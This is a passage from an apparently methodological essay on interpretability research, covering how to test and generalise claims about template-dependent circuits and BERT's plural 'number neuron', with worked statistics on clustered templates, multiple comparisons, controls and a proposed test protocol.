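Researchers disagree about what to do when circuits depend on the template. Franco and colleagues trace a circuit for each prompt and then look for groups. Rai and colleagues first group the prompts by which edges score highly, then search each group separately. Neither approach requires that what people call one task have one mechanism. Chen and colleagues' query localization relaxes a similar assumption about facts.

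Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about finding a mechanism for a whole task. They argue that because there are endless templates, nobody can be sure how changing a circuit will affect the model on an untested one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to control a model by editing its circuits. They suggest training models to use the same circuit for every template, and defining a task as the set of prompts that share a circuit.

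But a model may handle an endless number of templates with a limited number of mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues' 15 sentence types fell into only two groups, and the 30 combinations of wording and name order that Franco and colleagues studied also fell into two groups. The small agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia 1B kept working with relative clauses and extra adjectives. It is still worth looking for mechanisms that cover many templates, even if no single mechanism covers them all.

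Defining a task by its circuit also has a drawback, because if a prompt belongs to the task only when the model uses the circuit on it, the circuit will generalise across the task by definition. Grouping prompts by their scores carries a milder form of this risk, since a researcher can keep splitting the data until every group looks consistent. Rai and colleagues reduce the risk by treating the groups as hypotheses and testing each circuit on the other groups.

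The same approach would help with BERT's number neurons. In the original determiner sentences, about 44% of the neurons' contribution depended on the sentence. Grouping the sentences by their scores would show whether this 44% varies from one sentence to the next or comes from a few kinds of sentence that each rely on different neurons.

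## What counts as adequate evidence of generalisation

A finding needs more evidence the further a researcher wants to extend it. The claim "Neuron 1094 makes BERT more likely to choose 'these' and 'those' in BLiMP's determiner sentences" barely goes beyond the data. The claim "BERT has a neuron for plural noun phrases" covers an unlimited number of untested sentences, so an experiment that supports the first claim well can still be poor evidence for the second.

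Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. Yarkoni's *The generalizability crisis* contrasts fast generalisation, in which researchers assume that a result holds in all similar situations until someone finds an exception, with slow generalisation, in which they assume that it holds only under conditions like those tested. In one experiment, Plymouth students saw words related to cleanliness and then judged six moral dilemmas. A researcher who generalises fast would conclude that cleanliness affects moral judgement, while one who generalises slowly would conclude only that those words affected those students' ratings of the six dilemmas.

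### Naming the population

A researcher who wants to go beyond the tested prompts should start by stating where the finding ought to hold.

| | What Niu and colleagues tested for neuron 1094 | What "a neuron for plural noun phrases" implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Short sentences from BLiMP | Any English sentence |
| Words | 283 pairs of a determiner and a noun, and 24 modifiers | All nouns, and all modifiers that depend on number |
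| Constructions | A determiner before its noun, sometimes with an adjective in between | Noun phrases anywhere in a sentence |
| Models | One version of BERT-base | At least other training runs of BERT |

Wherever the two columns differ, the researcher needs either more evidence or a narrower claim.

Statisticians make a related distinction between fixed and random effects. In Yarkoni's definition, a factor is fixed if changing it would change the research question, and random if another study could use different examples of the same kind and still count as a replication. In a test of the plural neuron, grammatical number is fixed, while the nouns, verbs and templates are random. Determiners are fixed in a claim about "these" and "those", but random in a claim about plural determiners in general, because those two words then stand for all the others.

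In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of analysing words as if they were fixed and then drawing conclusions about language in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates it with two possible titles for the same brain-imaging paper. The first is about a brain region's response to "chair", "house" and "tree" compared with "run", "pay" and "speak", and the second is about its response to nouns compared with verbs. Testing those six words is enough to support the first title, but the second also covers thousands of words that were not tested.

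### Holding out whole templates

A search selects neurons because they did well on certain sentences, so researchers need different sentences to test them. Splitting the sentences at random, then searching one half and testing on the other, makes the test too easy. If there are 20 templates with 50 sentences each, each half will contain about 25 sentences from every template. A neuron that responds to a quirk of one template will pass, because the test half contains the same quirk.

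It is better to search for neurons on ten of the templates and test them on the other ten. The words should change too, because a neuron tied to "horses" could pass the test on any template that contains "horses".

| What is new in the test sentences | What the neuron could still be responding to |
|---|---|
| Only the combinations of words (a random split) | A quirk of the templates or of particular words |
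| Templates | Particular nouns or determiners |
| Nouns and determiners | A quirk of the templates |
| Templates, nouns and determiners | Something all the templates share, such as the position of the blank |
| Constructions as well | Something all the tested constructions share |

An experiment by Niu and colleagues shows why it matters to test with new words. They used ROME, a method that rewrites MLP weights, to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also chose "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used a plural verb after "The pilots near the taxi drivers". Anyone who had changed only the words after "authors" might have concluded that the edit affected plural subjects in general.

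Evidence also suggests that one template is a poor substitute for others. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models on differently worded prompts. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. A wording that helped with one example could hurt with another, and few wordings were best or worst throughout. These results concern the models' answers, not their neurons, but if neurons' effects vary in the same way, researchers can't correct for a template by subtracting a constant.

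Researchers should choose the templates and words before seeing any results. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, which is about experiments on spoken words, warns that freedom to choose the test items can contribute to false positives.

### How many observations a thousand sentences provide

Sentences from the same template tend to give similar results, so each extra one adds less information than a sentence from a new template. The design effect measures how much precision this costs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

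design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of sentences per template, and ρ is the within-template correlation. The correlation is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if all sentences from a template give the same result. Dividing the total number of sentences by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent sentences that would give the same precision.

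With 1,000 sentences from 20 templates, the number of sentences per template (m) is 50. If the correlation between sentences from the same template (ρ) is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, which leaves about 64 effective observations. A t-test that treats all 1,000 sentences as independent uses a standard error about four times too small (the square root of 15.7 is 3.96). A reported t statistic of 6 should therefore be about 1.5, which is not significant.

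| Templates | Sentences per template | Total sentences | Design effect | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 15.7 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 150.7 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Writing ten times as many sentences from the same 20 templates adds only about two effective observations. The effective number here can't exceed 67, which is the number of templates divided by ρ, however many sentences there are.

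The value of 0.3 is only an example. Most such correlations are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, although the range is very wide. Sentences from one template may well be more alike than students in one class. A researcher with a single template can't estimate ρ, because there are no differences between templates to measure.

The relevant correlation is the one for the neuron's effect. If a template makes "those" likely both before and after suppression, this shared increase cancels out when the researcher calculates the change, leaving only the differences in that change between templates.

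Sentences can share words as well as templates. If every one of w words appears in every one of k templates, the variance of the average effect is:

variance = T/k + W/w + E/(k × w)

Suppose the variance between templates (T) is 0.3, the variance between words (W) is 0.1, and the remaining variance (E) is 0.6. With 20 templates and 50 words, the variance of the mean is T/20 + W/50 + E/1000 = 0.0176. Doubling the number of words reduces this only to 0.0163, while doubling the number of templates reduces it to 0.0098. The search for BERT's number neurons used 283,000 prompts but only 1,000 frames, so its support for claims about other kinds of sentence depends mainly on how different those frames were.

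Ignoring this structure can badly distort statistical tests. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, standard tests can produce false positives at least ten times as often as they should. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several brain-imaging datasets and found that the usual methods inflated most test statistics by 50% to 200%. Their simulations also showed that adding participants worsens the inflation if the number of stimuli stays the same.

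Yarkoni gives an example that is much like a test with one template. Describing a criminal's face seems to make people worse at recognising it later. A replication had over 2,000 participants at 31 sites, but everyone saw the same video of the same person. Yarkoni reanalysed much of the data, allowing the effect to vary between videos. Even when this variation was smaller than the variation between sites, the data no longer ruled out an effect of zero.

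The simplest solution is to average the effect within each template and test those averages. With 20 templates, this means testing 20 numbers instead of 1,000. Another option is to resample whole templates, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with questions that have several paraphrases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar the results within each group are. A mixed-effects model can include random effects for both templates and words. None of these methods is reliable with only a few templates.

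### Pairs, effect sizes and null results

The t-test that Niu and colleagues used has another problem, because it treats the probabilities before and after suppression as two unrelated groups. Each "before" value belongs with the "after" value for the same prompt. Here are four invented prompts:

| Prompt | Probability of "those" before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
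| B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.03 |

The probability falls by a similar amount for every prompt. A paired test uses only these changes and gives an absolute t statistic of 7.3. An unpaired test compares the averages, 0.40 and 0.37, and gives only 0.17 because the difference between them is small relative to the variation between prompts.

Ignoring the pairs can hide a consistent effect, while ignoring shared templates makes an effect look more certain than it is. The p-values alone do not show which problem was larger in the BERT study.

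A correct p-value would still not show whether an effect is large enough to matter. *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) argues that words never occur at random, so with enough data researchers can almost always reject the hypothesis that two things are unrelated. A paired test at the usual 5% level can detect an average change as small as about 6% of one standard deviation with 1,000 independent prompts, and 0.4% with 283,000. Researchers should report the size of the change with a confidence interval, so that readers can judge whether it matters.

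A non-significant result is also poor evidence that a neuron has no effect on a word like "my", because the study may have had too few templates to detect one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* deals with this by setting equivalence bounds in advance. For a neuron, the researcher would choose the range of changes that counts as negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it.

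### Selecting from 36,864 neurons

If none of BERT's neurons had any effect, testing all 36,864 at the 5% level would still produce about 1,843 significant results. With independent, normally distributed noise, the largest score would typically be about four standard errors above zero.

One solution is a stricter threshold. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36,864, or about 0.0000014, the next smallest with 0.05/36,863, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies such corrections to every comparison a researcher makes, including those left out of the paper. Testing many words also requires correction, since testing two neurons on 24 modifiers at the 5% level would give an average of 2.4 false positives if neither neuron had any effect.

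Held-out templates are a simpler solution. The researcher can search all 36,864 neurons on one set of templates, choose one or two, and test only those on the other set. The correction for multiple comparisons then covers only the chosen neurons, and the new estimate is not inflated by picking the highest score.

Using a stricter significance threshold is not a substitute for testing on new templates. If a neuron responds to a quirk of one template, its effect on that template is real and can have an arbitrarily small p-value.

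### What each control rules out

The main controls address different alternative explanations. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a version of each in their study of agreement.

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | Suppresses other neurons from the same layer | Any disturbance of this size would have the same effect |
| Shuffled labels | Labels nouns "singular" or "plural" at random and repeats the search | The search would find equally good neurons for a meaningless distinction |
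| Meaning-only changes | Replaces words but keeps the grammar and number the same | The neuron responds to any change of meaning or unusual word |
| Split-half overlap | Searches two halves of the same data separately | Differences between templates are only noise in the search |

The random neurons should have activations similar to the chosen neuron's. Suppressing a neuron that is already close to zero changes almost nothing, so a comparison with inactive neurons would make nearly any active neuron look important.

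With shuffled labels, about half of the real plurals would be labelled "plural", so neuron 1094 would appear for roughly half of the word pairs under each label, instead of 100% and 0%. If no other neuron separated the labels cleanly in thousands of shuffles, luck in a large search could not explain the original result. But this control wouldn't reveal whether a neuron responds to a final "s" rather than to plurality, because that ending goes with the plural.

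Split-half overlap needs a random split within templates. This split suits the control because only the sample of sentences differs between the halves, though it is too easy as a test of generalisation.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

"This neuron handles plurals" could mean that the neuron is necessary for BERT to predict plural determiners, that it can cause BERT to predict them, or that it does nothing else. Each claim requires its own evidence.

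| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Take away the neuron's plural activation in a plural sentence | Plural determiners become less likely |
| Sufficiency | Give the neuron its plural activation in a singular sentence | Plural determiners become more likely |
| Specificity | Make the same changes and measure unrelated predictions | They stay about the same |

A neuron can be sufficient but not necessary if another neuron does the same job when the first is missing. It can be necessary but not sufficient if later layers respond only when several neurons are active together. The "critical neurons" that Qin and colleagues found were necessary for grammar, but they were not specific to it, because they were also necessary for mathematics, programming and everything else.

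A neuron's necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree. Neuron 1094, for example, contributes to BERT's choice of determiner but is rarely essential to it. Words that go with both singular and plural nouns provide only a limited test of specificity, because they are still determiners and adjectives in the same position. Testing sufficiency would require activating the neuron in singular sentences.

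Research on model editing suggests another demanding test, which is whether a change has the consequences it should. Niu and colleagues describe, for example, an edit that moves Watts Humphrey's university education from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then name Boston, not Dublin, as the city where he studied. Editing methods succeeded about 90% of the time on rephrased questions but only about 50% on questions about such consequences. A comparable test for neuron 1094 would be whether activating it also makes a plural verb more likely later in the sentence. If it does not, the neuron may affect only the choice of modifier.

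### Claims about other models

Testing a thousand templates on one copy of BERT provides only one observation about how models differ. Trott points out that researchers usually want general conclusions about language models but have no representative sample of them. The available models reflect what companies and laboratories chose to build.

Each of Trott's five ways of matching parts between models would lead to a different claim about a plural neuron:

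| Type of match | Claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model in the group has a neuron that makes plural determiners more likely |
| Development | The neuron begins to do so at a similar point in training |
| Position | The neuron is about four-fifths of the way through the layers |
| Relations | An earlier attention head supplies it with the noun's number |
| Configuration | Its weights lie in a similar region of the space of possible weights |

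Trott treats matching function as the minimum requirement for saying that two parts correspond, and the other matches as extra evidence. Trott's previous-token attention heads were much more consistent in when they developed during training than in which layer they were in. A single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head in each model attended to the previous token. The average correlation between two models' training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. But in the smallest model, these heads were in layer 3 in some training runs and layer 4 in others.

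If neurons behave like the attention heads Trott studied, researchers should not expect to find another BERT's plural neuron in layer 9. They should repeat the search in each model and compare what the neurons do. Trott's results are only suggestive for neurons, because the heads perform a very simple operation and all the models had the same training data. Trott also measured where the heads attended, not how they affected the models' predictions.

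### A protocol for the plural-determiner claim

A proper test could begin with the claim that neuron 1094 in layer 9 of BERT-base makes plural determiners more likely, relative to singular ones, when their noun is plural. The test could cover English sentences of up to 20 words in the constructions below, with ten templates for each construction.

| Use | Construction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Object | "Carl cures ___ horses" |
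| Search | After a preposition | "Carl walked past ___ horses" |
| Search | With an adjective | "Carl cures ___ old horses" |
| Test | Subject | "Yesterday ___ horses kicked Carl" |
| Test | Question | "Did ___ horses kick Carl?" |
| Test | Relative clause | "The farmer who sold ___ horses left" |
| Test | Number shown only by the verb | "Apparently ___ sheep were hungry" |

The subject templates begin with another word because this version of BERT distinguishes "These" from "these".

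The search would use only "this", "that", "these" and "those". The test would use "many" and "few" for the plural and "each" and "another" for the singular, none of which were among the 24 modifiers in the original study. The test would also use different nouns, which should include plurals that don't end in "s", such as "geese", and singular nouns that do, such as "bus".

Repeating the search with new templates would show whether the method finds neuron 1094 again. Even if it doesn't, the researcher should test that neuron on new sentences. This test needs no correction for selecting the neuron from 36,864 neurons, because its number has been public since 2024.

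For each prompt, let L be the average log probability of "many" and "few" minus that of "each" and "another". The researcher would replace the neuron's activation in the plural sentence with its activation in the matching singular sentence, and calculate:

share = (L before − L after) / (L before − L in the singular sentence)

If L is 3 before "horses", −3 before "horse" and 2.4 after the replacement, the share is 0.6/6, or 10%. Making the opposite replacement in the singular sentence would test sufficiency. To test specificity, the researcher could make the same replacements and measure predictions unrelated to number, such as the choice between "himself" and "herself".

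The analysis would average the share within each of the 40 test templates. If these averages have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval will be about ±3 points for the overall average and about ±7 points for a single construction with ten templates.

The researcher should decide in advance what share is too small to support the claim. With a minimum of 5%, for example, the following results would refute the claim or narrow it:

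| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval is below 5% | The claim is false for the stated range |
| The neuron affects "these" and "those", but not "many" and "few" | It supports demonstratives, not plural determiners |
| It works before "horses", but not before "geese" | It probably responds to the final "s" |
| It works everywhere except before "sheep" | It depends on the form of the noun |
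| Many random neurons with similar activations do as well | It has no special role |
| Unrelated predictions change just as much | Its effect is not specific to number |

With 1,000 random neurons for comparison, neuron 1094 would have to beat all of them to reach a p-value of about 0.001.

The 40 templates belong to only four constructions, so they are not 40 observations about constructions in general. The researcher should treat the constructions as fixed and report a result for each. If the neuron works in three of them but not in questions, the claim should exclude questions, even if the overall average is well above 5%.

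### Can any set of templates be enough?

English has infinitely many sentences, so any test leaves out nearly all of them. Wu and colleagues raise this objection about circuits, and no number of templates can fully remove it.

A random sample of templates can put an upper bound on how common exceptions are. If the neuron behaves as claimed in all 40 randomly sampled templates, then with 95% confidence it fails in no more than about 7% of the population they were drawn from. Getting that figure below 1% would take 299 templates without a single failure. This calculation doesn't apply to templates that a researcher makes up, because they are not a random sample. Taking sentences from a large collection of text would help, provided the researcher also samples rare constructions separately so that common ones do not dominate.

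It is better to limit the claim to a stated range of constructions. A researcher who has tested a neuron on objects, subjects, questions and relative clauses can claim that it works in those constructions without claiming that it works throughout English. Other researchers then also know where to look for exceptions.

A claim can be too narrow to be useful. Westfall and colleagues quote the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who wrote that many studies of verbal behaviour have "little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the exact materials used. That criticism is fair for a claim about 1,000 particular sentences, but it applies much less to a claim about all short sentences in four constructions. The broader claim covers many untested sentences, and a single well-chosen template could contradict it.
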